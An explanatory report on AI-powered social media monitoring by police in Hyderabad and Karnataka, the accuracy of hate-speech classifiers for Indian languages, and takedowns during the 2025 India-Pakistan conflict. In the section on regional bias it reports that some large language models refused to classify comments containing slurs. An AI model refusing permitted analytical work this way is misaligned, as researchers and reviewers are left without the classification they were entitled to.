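On 31 March 2026, Blue Cloud Softech Solutions, a Hyderabad company, told the Bombay Stock Exchange that the city's police had ordered servers and a product called Blura Saga for their Social Media Unit, according to The Hindu's *Hyderabad Police places order for AI-powered social media monitoring platform* (2026). The company's announcement, published in Lokmat Times as *Blue Cloud Softech Solutions Ltd (BCSSL) Receives Purchase Orders* (2026), advertised software that follows trends across platforms, identifies misinformation, measures public sentiment, alerts officials to "emerging narratives" and helps them issue clarifications.

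A day later, The Hindu's *Hyderabad’s AI-driven social media monitoring to curb harmful content* (2026) reported that police and the company were developing the platform together and that police had given the company detailed requirements. The official who expected the platform within two to three weeks said the aim was "digital patrolling". Police launched SOCEYE seven weeks after the company's announcement.

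SOCEYE is probably Blura Saga under a police name, or a larger system that includes it. The same force wanted both for the same work, and it seems unlikely that it would have bought one platform and built a separate one within two months. But police didn't name the company in the launch announcement, and Sajjanar said "we have engineered this AI ecosystem". The descriptions also differ. Only the company mentioned sentiment analysis, and only the police mentioned emergency calls and child abuse material. Neither the police nor the company has publicly confirmed the connection.

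The answer affects who could explain a mistake. If a supplier's model assigns the risk ratings, officers may not know why it rated a post as high risk, and the supplier may treat the reason as a trade secret. Tech Observer's *Hyderabad Police deploys AI platform to monitor social media* reported that the company did not disclose the price and that the police did not answer the publication's questions. It also said critics fear that sentiment analysis could misread context and mark legitimate criticism as a problem. AASMA's sorting into positive and negative had the same weakness.

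The stated purpose also changed. In April, officials told The Hindu that they were responding to a surge in "cyber mob harassment" of actors, bureaucrats and other public figures, and that the platform would flag abuse and defamation. By May, Sajjanar was talking about people who incite unrest. Both problems are real, but software that looks for hostile posts about bureaucrats will also find many complaints about the government.

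### Files on people whom no court has convicted

Indian police have long kept *history sheets*, files used to keep watch on people they regard as habitual offenders. On 30 October 2024, Telangana's Cyber Security Bureau told police units to open sheets on cyber offenders, including people accused over social media posts, according to South First's *In Congress ruled Telangana, social media posts are enough* (2025). In September 2025, the state's police chief ordered strict compliance and reported that units had already opened 69 sheets. Later that month, a senior cybercrime officer in Hyderabad told inspectors to open them on people repeatedly accused in social media cases.

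The police could act under existing law. Standing Order 600-1 of the state's police manual lets officers keep a sheet on a "suspect" with no convictions whom they believe to be a habitual offender or gang member. Each sheet records the person's aliases, associates and methods, and units report on their compliance every quarter. The police chief also relied on Section 111 of the criminal code, which includes cybercrime in its definition of organised crime.

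Soma Bharat Kumar, a senior lawyer, told South First that speech on social media cannot be organised crime and that people who feel wronged by a post can sue for defamation. The wording of Section 111 largely supports him, because it covers crimes committed for a syndicate and for material benefit. That description fits a fraud ring far better than an angry post. Many of the 69 sheets may concern fraudsters, since the police chief called their subjects cybercriminals and gave no separate figure for social media cases.

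Kodali Srinivas, a rights activist, made the more practical objection that police pursue harmless criticism from the opposition and leave the ruling party's supporters alone. He accepted that police should be able to arrest people whose posts harm others, and he said political parties run abusive online campaigns. He said officers know that some cases will fail in court, but the repeated trips to the police station are themselves a punishment. A history sheet makes this worse because it can be based on accusations, and police decide how many accusations to register.

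Some evidence supports his worry about politics. In June 2026 the same Cyber Security Bureau cited Section 79(3)(b) when it asked X to remove a post in which a leader of the opposition Bharat Rashtra Samithi mocked the chief minister, Revanth Reddy, according to The News Minute's *BRS leader mocks CM Revanth for saying Hitler inspired him*. Reddy had said that Hitler inspired the name of HYDRAA, a state agency, apparently confusing a villainous organisation in Marvel comics with a real Nazi group. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Indian police invoke anti-terror law to unmask anonymous news handle TeluguScribe* (2026) describes how state police used anti-terror law to try to identify who runs that account. The Quint's *Hyderabad Cybercrime Police Book Meta India Head Over PM Modi Posts* reported that the city's cybercrime police had opened cases against the head of Meta India over posts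 about the prime minister.

Police have not reported opening a history sheet because of a SOCEYE flag, but they could easily use its output to do so. SOCEYE lists accounts that repeatedly share sensitive posts, and the police manual lets officers open a history sheet on someone they believe to be a repeat offender. Officers could enter people who reshare the same posts in the sheet's space for associates.

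### Karnataka's Social Media Analytics Solution

On 5 February 2026, Karnataka's Cabinet approved spending Rs 67.26 crore (672.6 million rupees) on a Social Media Analytics Solution for the Home Department. According to The News Minute, the Cabinet was told that the system would send real-time alerts, map threats by location, and detect hate speech, deepfakes, networks of automated accounts and "multilingual narratives". Deccan Herald reported in an editorial that the system would monitor Facebook, YouTube, X and Instagram and trace the origin of false posts.

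The multilingual claim is the hardest to assess because the official description doesn't list the languages covered or give any test results. Besides Kannada, the state's main language, Karnataka's people speak Urdu, Telugu, Tamil, Marathi, Tulu and Konkani, among others. Software described as multilingual could recognise the same rumour in Kannada and Urdu, which would be useful because a rumour can move between communities that don't read each other's posts. It could also work well in English and Hindi but poorly in Tulu.

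Law Minister HK Patil said the system would not apply to mainstream news outlets, but that "fake media banners and houses will not be spared". This would protect established newspapers from notices like the one The Siasat Daily received in Hyderabad, but much would then depend on which outlets the state recognises. A Kannada reporter with a YouTube channel might not be exempt, while a recognised television station would be exempt even if it broadcast a false rumour. A crowd may react the same way to a rumour from either source.

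Patil also said the system would work without human interference and that no party or government would benefit from it. He may have meant that politicians could not choose its targets. But he also said it would alert the authorities, who would still decide how to respond. Before the first alert, people would also have chosen the posts used to train the software, the topics it covers and the confidence level required to flag a post. A party could use those choices to target its critics without interfering with individual alerts.

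Even the purpose is uncertain. Patil listed child trafficking, terror attacks, hate speech and fake news as targets. The state's information technology department had judged the wider project, the Information Disorder Tackling Unit, crucial for controlling misinformation before elections to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The last Lok Sabha election was in 2024 and the next isn't due until 2029, so the department may have been reusing an argument from an older proposal. Monitoring election misinformation also means that the government monitors posts about its own rivals.

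The government has not publicly confirmed any stage beyond the Cabinet's approval. Patil said the state would deploy software, and his statement that "law will come later" suggests the government did not intend to wait for legislation.

### The hate speech bill

Karnataka's governor reserved the Karnataka Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill, 2025, for the President of India instead of signing it, citing vague definitions and the danger that it would suppress legitimate dissent, according to Deccan Herald. A reserved bill becomes law only if the President assents. The President acts on the advice of the central government, which the BJP leads, and the Constitution sets no deadline for a decision.

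Deccan Herald argued that software trained on vague legal standards would turn poor drafting into "automated overreach". The risk would be serious if the bill became law, because engineers need labelled examples of each category, and people can't label hate speech consistently if its definition is unclear. Patil said the state would act under existing laws for now. Those laws already cover promoting enmity and outraging religious feelings, which are also imprecise categories.

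The bill would not solve the problem with the monitoring system because it covers hateful speech and hate crimes, not what the state may collect, how long it may keep posts or whom it must tell after a mistake. India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right and that the state may restrict it only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. The government could argue that people who post publicly have given up much of their privacy, and the court has never settled whether that justifies bulk monitoring. The national data protection act does little to limit monitoring because it gives agencies broad exemptions for security and public order.

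Hyderabad police also cited no law authorising or limiting the search itself when they announced SOCEYE, though they have powers to request removals and demand records after finding a post. Karnataka at least put its plan before the Cabinet and announced the price, whereas Hyderabad's purchase became public because a company had to inform its shareholders. Hyderabad has explained more about the role of people, with officials telling The Hindu that alerts would go to human reviewers. Only Hyderabad has results to discuss, though we can learn little from the figures of 85 and 126 without knowing the number of mistakes.

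Hyderabad's police have continued to buy AI systems. In August 2026 Sajjanar described command vehicles that would count crowds and identify offenders by facial recognition (Farooq, 2026, *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres*). In November his successor, Mahesh Bhagwat, inspected a pilot police station whose AI tools will connect to the police database and surveillance network (IANS, 2026, *Hyderabad's Panjagutta to become India's first AI-powered police station*). If the police connected SOCEYE to these systems, officers could search for accounts by face, as Nagpur's police already can.

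### Would early warning have helped?

Supporters of permanent monitoring argue that a system must already be running when a rumour starts. Deccan Herald criticised Karnataka's plan but accepted that a single post can ignite tensions within minutes and that early warning could save lives in a state with a history of such incidents.

The Puranapul case supports this argument fairly well. The crowd grew while messages circulated, and at least one message contained a false claim that police could refute. If software had detected the story about the main idol shortly after midnight, an officer could have posted a photograph of the undamaged idol. Blue Cloud advertises help with this kind of clarification, which doesn't require removing posts or arresting anyone. A false alarm would lead to little more than an unnecessary statement.

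The Gudimalkapur incident doesn't support the case for SOCEYE. According to Rasul Sheikh, three or four young men questioned him, one of them made a phone call, and 10 to 12 more arrived. SOCEYE cannot listen to phone calls. Police reached the truck quickly and heard that it contained plywood, so they had the information they needed, and better monitoring of X would not have changed how they handled the crowd. Majid Hussain, a local AIMIM legislator, blamed that handling. He said the inspector had talked only of a cane charge while residents were telling him that the truck held plywood, and that police should have calmed people down.

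The main objection to permanent monitoring is that the software makes mistakes. Deccan Herald warned that AI struggles with sarcasm, local dialects and cultural nuance, so harmless posts could lead to legal harassment. A much larger share of flags would be wrong on quiet days, when few posts incite violence. As a made-up but plausible example, suppose the software reads 100,000 posts a day, finds 90% of those that incite violence and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On the day of a riot, when perhaps 1,000 posts incite violence, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 990, so nearly half its flags would be right. On an ordinary day with 20 such posts, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

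The software works equally well on both days, but there is much less for it to find on the quiet one. At one minute per flag, an officer would need about 17 hours to review a quiet day's list, which would use up much of the labour that Hyderabad's police hope to save. Reviewers who reject 98 flags out of 100 may also stop reading carefully. The pilot covered two violent incidents, so its error rate, if police published it, would probably be lower than SOCEYE's in everyday use.

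SOCEYE's event-based searches avoid much of this problem. Police could choose keywords for a procession or a clash, search for a few days and then stop, and they would have a specific reason to look at each post they collected. The continuous watch on listed accounts is harder to justify, because the list can grow indefinitely and nobody outside the police knows who is on it. People whom officers wrongly put on a watch list or a suspect sheet may never find out, whereas someone who loses a post by mistake can see that it has gone and complain to the platform.

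## How accurately software detects communal incitement in Indian languages

The announcements of Garuda Drushti, SOCEYE and Karnataka's system gave no error rates, so most public evidence on accuracy comes from university researchers, who ask people to label posts and count how often a model gives the same labels. These scores show which kinds of posts current methods handle badly, and police software probably has trouble with the same kinds. They do not measure the accuracy of the police tools, which may use different models, look for different things and read different posts.

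### Thirteen thousand Bengali comments

The test closest to police work uses Bengali, the main language of Bangladesh and of the Indian state of West Bengal. For *Mapping Violence* (2024), Tasnim, Sen Gupta and colleagues gathered 30,000 comments from pages popular with Bengali speakers and kept about 13,000. They left out comments that were in Roman letters or included words from other languages, so the dataset lacks much of the mixed writing that Indian police would see.

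Two people labelled each comment, and an expert resolved any disagreement. A psychologist checked each annotator's labels for personal bias, and an expert board approved the final labels. The team then used software to check for anomalies, looked for more examples of the rarer types, and revised the instructions before the next batch. The eight annotators were social scientists, and most belonged to groups that the comments attacked.

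The researchers called a comment violent if it was hostile in any way, from an insult to a threat. They sorted these comments by target: a religious group, an ethnic group, some other group such as the speakers of a language, or no community. About 4% of all comments (517) expressed a wish to harm someone or encouraged others to do it, including prayers for God to do the harm. The scores therefore mostly measure how well software finds hostility, a much wider category than incitement.

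About 65% of the comments were non-violent. Most of the hostile ones targeted no community, 1,221 targeted a religious group, and 208 targeted an ethnic group. The test set had 40 ethnic cases, so a handful of comments could noticeably change the score for that class.

### BanglaBERT's scores

BanglaBERT is a language model that learned to spot words its developers had replaced in text from 110 Bangla websites, according to Page, Mangalvedhekar and colleagues (2023) in *Mavericks at BLP-2023 Task 1*. Researchers can then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled comments until it can assign the labels itself.

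To score a model on several classes, researchers first calculate an F1 score for each class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, though the ordinary average of the two is 0.5. Macro F1 is the average over all *n* classes:

Macro F1 = (F1 of class 1 + F1 of class 2 + … + F1 of class *n*) ÷ *n*

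A class with 40 comments counts as much as a class with 600, so a model can't get a good score by ignoring the rare classes.

Tasnim and colleagues fine-tuned BanglaBERT and got a macro F1 of 0.37. The model's accuracy was 67%, but labeling every comment non-violent would have been 64% accurate. Khondoker, Taufik and colleagues (2025), in *How Effectively Can BERT Models Interpret Context*, later tried to raise the macro F1, first by giving the rare classes more weight in training. Recall for ethnic hostility rose from 0.35 to 0.72, but precision fell from 0.50 to 0.21, so about four in five flags in that class were wrong.

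The researchers then tried to create more examples by having software paraphrase the existing ones, but it often changed the meaning. One comment said the country would burn if the Rohingya, a Muslim minority from Myanmar, got no place in it. The paraphrase warned of fire if nobody caught them. Finally, the researchers searched other collections totalling 300,000 Bengali comments, as well as YouTube and Twitter, and added 1,794 real comments that people had labelled. With these, BanglaBERT reached a macro F1 of 0.60. A majority vote of five fine-tuned models reached 0.63.

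| Target of the hostility | Original comments | Labels added later | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious group | 1,221 | 300 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Ethnic group | 208 | 508 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Other group | 62 | 1,073 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| No community | 3,128 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Macro average | | | | | 0.60 | 0.63 |

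The single model had its lowest F1 on religious hostility, the class that matters most for riots like those in Ujjain and Nagpur. About half of the comments it flagged as religiously hostile were not, and it missed more than half of those that were. The ensemble did better on this class, but its F1 was still only 0.57.

The improvement from 0.37 to 0.60 may also be partly an artefact of how the researchers selected the data. The two classes that improved most got most of their examples from the added comments, which the researchers had picked out of larger collections using a fine-tuned BanglaBERT. They appear to have split the data into training and test sets after adding these comments. If so, part of the test consisted of comments that a very similar model had already recognised, and the hostile comments it missed never entered the dataset.

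Reported accuracy also depends on the choice of score. Khondoker and colleagues describe a 2021 contest to detect communal bias in about 12,000 comments in Meitei, Bengali, Hindi and English. The best system for that task had a micro F1 of 0.834, but micro F1 counts every comment equally, so the most common class affects it most. When systems had to detect aggression, gender bias and communal bias together, the best overall score was 0.371.

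### Mistakes made with high confidence

Models like BanglaBERT give each label a score between 0 and 1, which people usually read as the model's confidence. BanglaBERT gave some of its wrong labels high scores, so an officer who checked only the low-scoring posts would miss those mistakes.

In one of these, a commenter accused someone of insulting Islam to get a German visa, and challenged them to try criticising Christianity in Germany. The annotators had judged the comment hostile but not communal, but BanglaBERT labelled it religious hostility with high confidence. The researchers used LIME, a method that removes words from a text and records how the result changes, and found that "Muslim", "Islam" and "Christian" had pushed the model towards that label.

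They also listed the ten words that contributed most to the religious label, including "Hindu", "Muslim", "Quran", "infidel" and "destruction". Of the non-communal comments that the model wrongly labelled religious, 65% contained at least one of these words. They did not report how many correctly labelled non-communal comments also contained them, so this figure is only suggestive. The pattern is still worrying for police work, because an accurate report of the burnt cloth in Nagpur would contain several of these words.

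Khondoker and colleagues also offer a less convincing explanation. BanglaBERT represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers, and its vectors for "human" and "religion" point in almost the same direction. They argue that this makes ordinary comments look religious. But they did not check how similar the vectors for unrelated words are, and models of this kind often place most words close together. The multilingual model mBERT kept the same words much further apart and still did worse, with an F1 of 0.42 for religious hostility.

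Some of the model's confident predictions were counted as errors because of faulty labels. It gave a score of 0.94 for ethnic hostility to a joke that changed a proverb about inviting trouble into "digging a canal to bring Rohingyas". Annotators had labelled the joke non-violent, so the prediction counted as an error, but the researchers thought the label was wrong. They reviewed 300 errors and found that 54 of them (18%), including a rhyme about a fox drawing a rooster on a wall, involved either a wrong label or a comment that nobody could classify without more context.

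### Why most flags can be wrong

Benchmarks contain far more hostile posts than police would find by reading everything in a city, so precision drops in the field just as it does on quiet days. If *b* is the share of posts that incite, *r* is recall, and *f* is the share of innocent posts that the software wrongly flags, then:

Precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a tool scans one million posts, 0.5% of them inciting, and flags 80% of the inciting posts and 5% of the rest. It flags 4,000 inciting posts and 49,750 innocent ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 7%. If 5% of the posts are inciting, as might happen after a riot, it makes 40,000 correct flags and 47,500 wrong ones, and its precision rises to about 46%. The table shows two other cases for the same hypothetical tool.

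| Share of posts in the category | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% (violent hate speech on Twitter) | 200 | 49,988 | 0.4% |
| 0.5% (a quiet day, assumed) | 4,000 | 49,750 | 7% |
| 5% (after a riot, assumed) | 40,000 | 47,500 | 46% |
| 36% (hostile comments in the Bengali dataset) | 288,000 | 32,000 | 90% |

This tool would have a precision of 90% on the Bengali dataset, but if police used it on an ordinary day, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. For half its flags to be correct when 0.5% of posts are inciting, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4%.

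The lowest share in the table comes from real posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, and trained native speakers labeled a sample of 540,000. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. None of the eight languages is native to India, and shares would surely be higher in India after a riot, but an assumption of 0.5% for an ordinary day looks high.

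They then tested detectors on the sample. None achieved both high precision and high recall in any language, and results were especially poor for non-European languages. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model released in late 2025, found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging a great many harmless ones. Many of the tweets that the other models scored as most hateful were merely rude, and some quoted hate speech to discuss it.

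The same models were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Roughly one tweet in 22 in that group was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. This supports SOCEYE's sorting of posts into high, medium and low risk if officers use the rating to decide what to read first. It doesn't support removing a post because of its rating, since about 21 of every 22 tweets in the top group were not hateful.

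### Posts about events the model has not seen

A riot brings new names, places and insults. Most benchmarks don't test how well software handles them, because researchers shuffle the posts before splitting them, so the test set contains the same events as the training set.

In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments from July and August 2024, when student-led protests brought down Bangladesh's government. They divided the comments into five phases, from the first protests through an internet blackout and the fall of the government to a flood. Models trained on earlier phases lost 19 to 28 points of F1, on a scale of 100, when they classified comments from later ones, although the language and platforms had barely changed in those seven weeks.

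The models classified comments as positive, negative or neutral, which is a different and easier task than finding incitement. But it is very close to AASMA's sorting of posts into positive and negative. Some of the loss must also come from the change of subject between a flood and a revolution. Police have the same problem, because software trained on posts about a tomb in Maharashtra would next have to assess posts about a temple in Hyderabad.

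Retraining a model is too slow to help during a riot. Alim and colleagues spent about eight months labelling their comments, whereas the Nagpur violence lasted four hours. A large language model can classify comments without retraining if someone writes instructions and a few examples. With seven examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got 76% of the comments right, while Gemma, a much smaller model from Google, reached 78% after fine-tuning. Prompting may be more practical despite its slightly lower score, because an officer could write seven examples on the morning of a riot.

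Slang also changes meaning over time. In Britain, for example, *gammon*, a word for ham, became an insult. *Hatevolution* (2025) reports that English detectors performed unevenly on posts from 2017 to 2022, apparently because they relied on older, better-documented meanings. Indian code words such as "peacefuls" could mislead a model in the same way.

Sarcasm causes similar mistakes. Models in the Bangladesh study often missed comments that looked positive but were meant as ridicule. Showing a model the post that a comment was answering raised its score by 7 to 11 points, so software that collects comments by keyword and discards the posts above them would miss an easy improvement.

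Software has done better on comments that are explicitly about riots. In a 2023 contest, teams classified YouTube comments about nine violent incidents in Bangladesh and West Bengal as direct violence, passive violence or neither. Page and colleagues, who came tenth, scored a macro F1 of 0.737. Their best single model, BanglaBERT, scored 0.79 on the development data and 0.73 on the final test. About 15% of the training comments were classed as direct violence, again far more than police would see in an ordinary week.

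### Dialects and mixed languages

*BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026), a survey of more than 200 datasets for Indian languages, found that most work concentrates on a few well-resourced languages. It lists hate speech datasets in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Assamese, Odia and Telugu, among others, but the quality and documentation of the resources vary widely.

Even in a well-studied language such as Bangla, software that recognises an insult in the standard form may miss it in a dialect. Researchers could test for this with *BIDWESH* (Fayaz, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 9,183 sentences. Native speakers produced it by translating 3,061 standard Bangla comments, about half of them hateful, into the dialects of Barishal, Noakhali and Chittagong. Fayaz and colleagues did not run the test themselves, so they give no accuracy figure. Because the sentences are translations, the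 dataset also lacks insults that exist only in a dialect, which would probably be the hardest to detect.

Code-mixing is a separate problem for models. *Neither Here Nor There* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses about 21,000 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari script, and Hinglish, a mixture of the two in Roman letters. Given a sentence in one version, a model had to pick the matching sentence from 11 candidates in another. The widely used model mBERT found the Hindi match for an English sentence 75% of the time, but the Hinglish match for a Hindi sentence only 26% of the time. Guessing would succeed 9% of the time.

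They also found that the models relied much more on English words than on Hindi ones in Hinglish sentences. This makes communal abuse harder to detect when the slur is in Hindi and the English words are harmless. Training the models to represent all three versions similarly made them more consistent, raising mBERT's consistency score on hate speech from 0.52 to 0.60. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake in all three languages.

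Fayaz and colleagues mention a 2024 detector that translated mixed Hindi-English posts before classifying them and reached an F1 of 0.73. That is a respectable score on its own test, but it is again uncertain how many harmless posts the software would flag in a real city.

### Hostility between regions

*IndRegBias* (Panda, Anil and Shukla, 2026) is a study of prejudice against people from particular parts of India. It uses 25,000 comments in English and mixed languages from Reddit and YouTube, 52% of which were biased. The biased comments included flattering stereotypes such as "Himachalis are so sweet", which would not concern the police.

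Without any training on the dataset, the best models reached an F1 of 0.78. Three others, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, got 0.69. A program that called every comment biased would get the same F1, with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 1. Fine-tuning raised two versions of Qwen, another Chinese model, to 0.90.

The models did much worse at judging how serious the bias was. For severe comments, which promoted discrimination or dehumanised people, the best F1 score was 0.45 without training on the dataset and 0.53 with it. Police would most want to find these comments, which are also the most likely to bring someone to a police station.

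Several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Indian model Sarvam-M, also sometimes refused to classify comments with slurs, because their safety training led them to handle analysing abuse like producing it. A monitoring tool that recorded a refusal as "no problem found" would miss some of the worst posts. Its engineers could avoid this by sending every refusal to an officer.

Panda and colleagues report no scores by state, so their results can't show how accuracy varies between states. About 40% of the biased comments in the dataset targeted southern India, 26% the north, 5% the north-east and 2% the centre. Central India, which includes Ujjain and Bhopal, has only about 260 examples, so scores for that region would be uncertain and a model would have few examples to train on.

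### Testing one skill at a time

Unlike a single score, functional tests reveal what a model gets wrong, because each one checks a particular skill with sentences people wrote for the purpose. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides such tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and combines them with an earlier set for Singapore that includes Tamil. A template might threaten to keep attacking a group until it leaves, or express respect for the group. The researchers insert the names of different groups into each template and check whether the model's answer is right.

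OpenAI's o3 model scored an F1 of 0.89 in Indonesian and 0.86 in Tamil. Google's Gemini scored 0.85 and 0.81, respectively. Smaller models that anyone can download were often much weaker in Tamil, and one scored only 0.55. Newer models would probably do better. But the Tamil test sentences were written for Singapore, so even a perfect score would not guarantee that a model understands Chennai slang.

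Most models recognised direct threats and slurs easily. They did worst on sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, because these contain the same words. They also struggled with local slang and with negation, such as sentences that deny a hateful claim. Fine-tuning on social media posts helped in most cases but made some models worse, including one whose Indonesian score fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

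The failure on quoted hate is the most serious of these for police, because people who quote a threat to report it, or repeat a rumour to deny it, are the most likely to calm a crowd.

The functional tests used short written sentences, mostly in a single language, and the designers left code-mixed text for later. The designers also kept only sentences on which three native speakers agreed. That makes sense for a diagnostic test, but it removes ambiguous posts, which take up much of a reviewer's time. Two-thirds of the sentences in the tests for the four new languages were hateful, so the scores can't predict precision on real posts either.

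### Images, reels and annotators who disagree

Nearly all of these tests used written text, whereas the Ujjain posts were mostly video. Research on other formats includes a 2021 system, cited by Fayaz and colleagues, that classified Bengali memes using both image and text and scored an F1 of 0.83. For reels, transcription errors add to the classifier's own. If transcription garbled one inciting reel in ten beyond use, a classifier with 80% recall would find only about 72% of all inciting reels. It would do worse if the speakers used a dialect or shouted over a crowd.

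People also disagree about what the right answer is. Researchers measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

Kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means annotators agreed completely, and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would produce. The Bangladesh sentiment labels had a kappa of 0.73 and the regional bias labels 0.91, with 0.83 for the finer judgements of severity and target. These figures are good, but they measure only agreement between annotators. The 14 people who labelled the Bangladesh comments were all undergraduates, and the comments were about an uprising that students had led. They may have agreed closely on what counted as negative because they had similar views of the events.

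Tasnim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not have annotators from every group that the comments attacked, and that some annotators didn't know every dialect. People outside the target group find subtle insults the hardest to label. The problem is smaller for extreme hate speech, since Tonneau and colleagues found that annotators agreed most about the worst posts.

The annotators followed researchers' guidelines, not section 196 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, so even a model that copied their judgements perfectly could not show that a post was illegal.

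### The government's request to Meta

In August 2026 Indian officials complained about the same mistakes in Meta's software. They told the company to have people check the removals its AI proposed, according to unnamed officials cited in Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and senior officials had met Meta executives, including global affairs chief Joel Kaplan, between 5 and 10 August. Meta had earlier taken down a post by the prime minister, Narendra Modi, during student protests in Delhi.

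In another example, an official said Meta's system had automatically removed a government body's Facebook post because it contained the phrase "pro-Khalistan". The post reported that law enforcement agencies had extradited "pro-Khalistan" fugitives, people wanted in connection with the campaign for a separate Sikh state. Officials believed the software looked only for fixed keywords on Meta's three platforms, and they said X had a similar problem. Neither Meta nor the ministry answered the newspaper's questions, so this explanation comes only from government officials.

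If the account is right, Meta's system confused mentioning something with supporting it, as models did in the functional tests. The remedy the officials proposed is sensible, because a person reading the extradition notice would have understood it in seconds.

The argument applies at least as strongly to the government's own software. An officer who sends a platform a notice because a tool flagged a post is relying on the same kind of classifier, and a mistaken notice has legal force, unlike a mistaken Meta rule. Hyderabad's police have said that people will review SOCEYE's alerts, which is what the ministry asked of Meta. But the two removals that officials complained about were of the state's own posts, and the state could raise them with Meta's senior executives, which a shopkeeper whose post is removed cannot do.

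Human review also needs enough reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software scores tweets and people read the highest-scoring ones. With as many moderators as platforms reported having, the system prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech.

### What an audit would need

An auditor could check a police tool in much the same way that Tonneau and colleagues audited a platform. The auditor would take a random sample of the posts the tool had scanned, have independent speakers of each language label them without seeing the tool's labels, and compare the two sets of labels.

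Precision takes little work to measure. An auditor who read 500 randomly chosen flags from the quiet day in the example would probably get an estimate within about two percentage points of the true 7%.

Recall takes far more work to measure. The tool would have left 946,250 posts unflagged, and only 1,000 of those would be inciting. An auditor who read 1,000 unflagged posts would expect to find about one. Finding 100 missed posts, enough for a reasonable estimate, would mean reading about 95,000. Auditors could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from posts that scored just below the tool's threshold, then adjusting the totals for the uneven sampling.

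Police could run functional tests much sooner and at little cost. A few hundred sentences in Telugu, Urdu and Hinglish would be enough to test whether SOCEYE mistakes a fact-checker's correction for a rumour. Local journalists and members of the communities concerned could write them. Police could publish the results by language without revealing which accounts they watch.

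## Account blocking during the India–Pakistan conflict of 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, a tourist town in Indian-administered Kashmir. They asked people whether they were Hindu or Muslim before shooting, according to *India-Pakistan conflict risks deepening religious tensions* (Kapoor, 2025). India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India launched missile strikes that it called Operation Sindoor, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

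City and state police ran the monitoring in Nagpur and Hyderabad, but the central government took the largest measures during this conflict. X said it had received orders to block more than 8,000 accounts.

### Deepfakes, television and hate speech

*Digital Aftershocks* (Agarwal, 2025) reports that within hours of the attack, people were passing off AI-generated pictures of bodies and militants as photographs of the scene. Pro-Pakistani accounts claimed that India had staged the killings. The Indian defence think tank CENJOWS (2025) reported that during the fighting, someone faked a recording of India's army chief telling battalions to retreat. A fake video showed a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Uzair Rizvi, a fact-checker in Delhi, told the Reuters Institute that he had examined about 70 different false posts by the end of 7 May (*Truth is the casualty*).

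On 8 May, Indian television channels also falsely reported that the port of Karachi had been destroyed and that Islamabad had fallen, according to the news site Global Voices (2025). Zee News called a dead civilian named Iqbal a terrorist, and Republic World called him a top militant commander. Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) describes protests by local residents and a June 2025 court order for police to open a case against Zee News and News18.

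Hostility towards Indian Muslims also rose. Kapoor reported that India Hate Lab, an NGO, recorded at least 64 anti-Muslim hate speech events in the ten days after the attack. Someone shot a biryani shop owner in Agra in "retribution", and protesters in Hyderabad vandalised the Karachi Bakery, whose owners are Hindus. But the journalist Nirupama Subramanian noted that there had been no riot.

According to Agarwal, most of the false material spread through Telegram and WhatsApp, and much of it was not outright incitement. For example, a picture of the god Krishna fighting the attackers paid tribute to the victims but also hinted at collective Muslim guilt. Software that collects public posts would miss the private messages, and an officer would struggle to identify an offence in the picture.

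### Maharashtra Cyber's 5,000 posts

On 10 May an official of Maharashtra Cyber, the agency that had searched for posts about the Nagpur riot, said it had removed about 5,000 posts containing fake news about the conflict. Telangana Today's *Maharashtra Cyber cell takes down 5,000 social media posts with misinformation* (2025) reports that the posts concerned army movements, operations and retaliation by neighbouring countries. The agency sent notices to the platforms.

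It is less clear how the agency found the posts. *Maharashtra Cyber Department Removes 5,000 Fake Posts, Issues Warning On Fake News* (Rahul M, 2025) reported that the agency had intensified its surveillance of online platforms and asked the public to report misleading content. *Fake war news spreads panic* (India TV, 2025) says the agency was also working with platforms and central agencies. None of these reports mentions AI. Officers may well have used software to search for posts, but there is no evidence that a model decided which ones were false.

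The figure of 5,000 removals is also doubtful. Two days later, an official of the same agency said it had taken down 38 of 83 fake news posts, according to The Week's *Cyber attacks on India continue even after understanding with Pak* (2025). The smaller figures may come from a separate campaign. Lokmat Times' *Mumbai* instead describes the 83 as suspicious IP addresses and the 38 as accounts. If platforms removed only 38 of every 83 posts the agency identified, it would have had to identify nearly 11,000 to get 5,000 removed.

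### The central blocking orders

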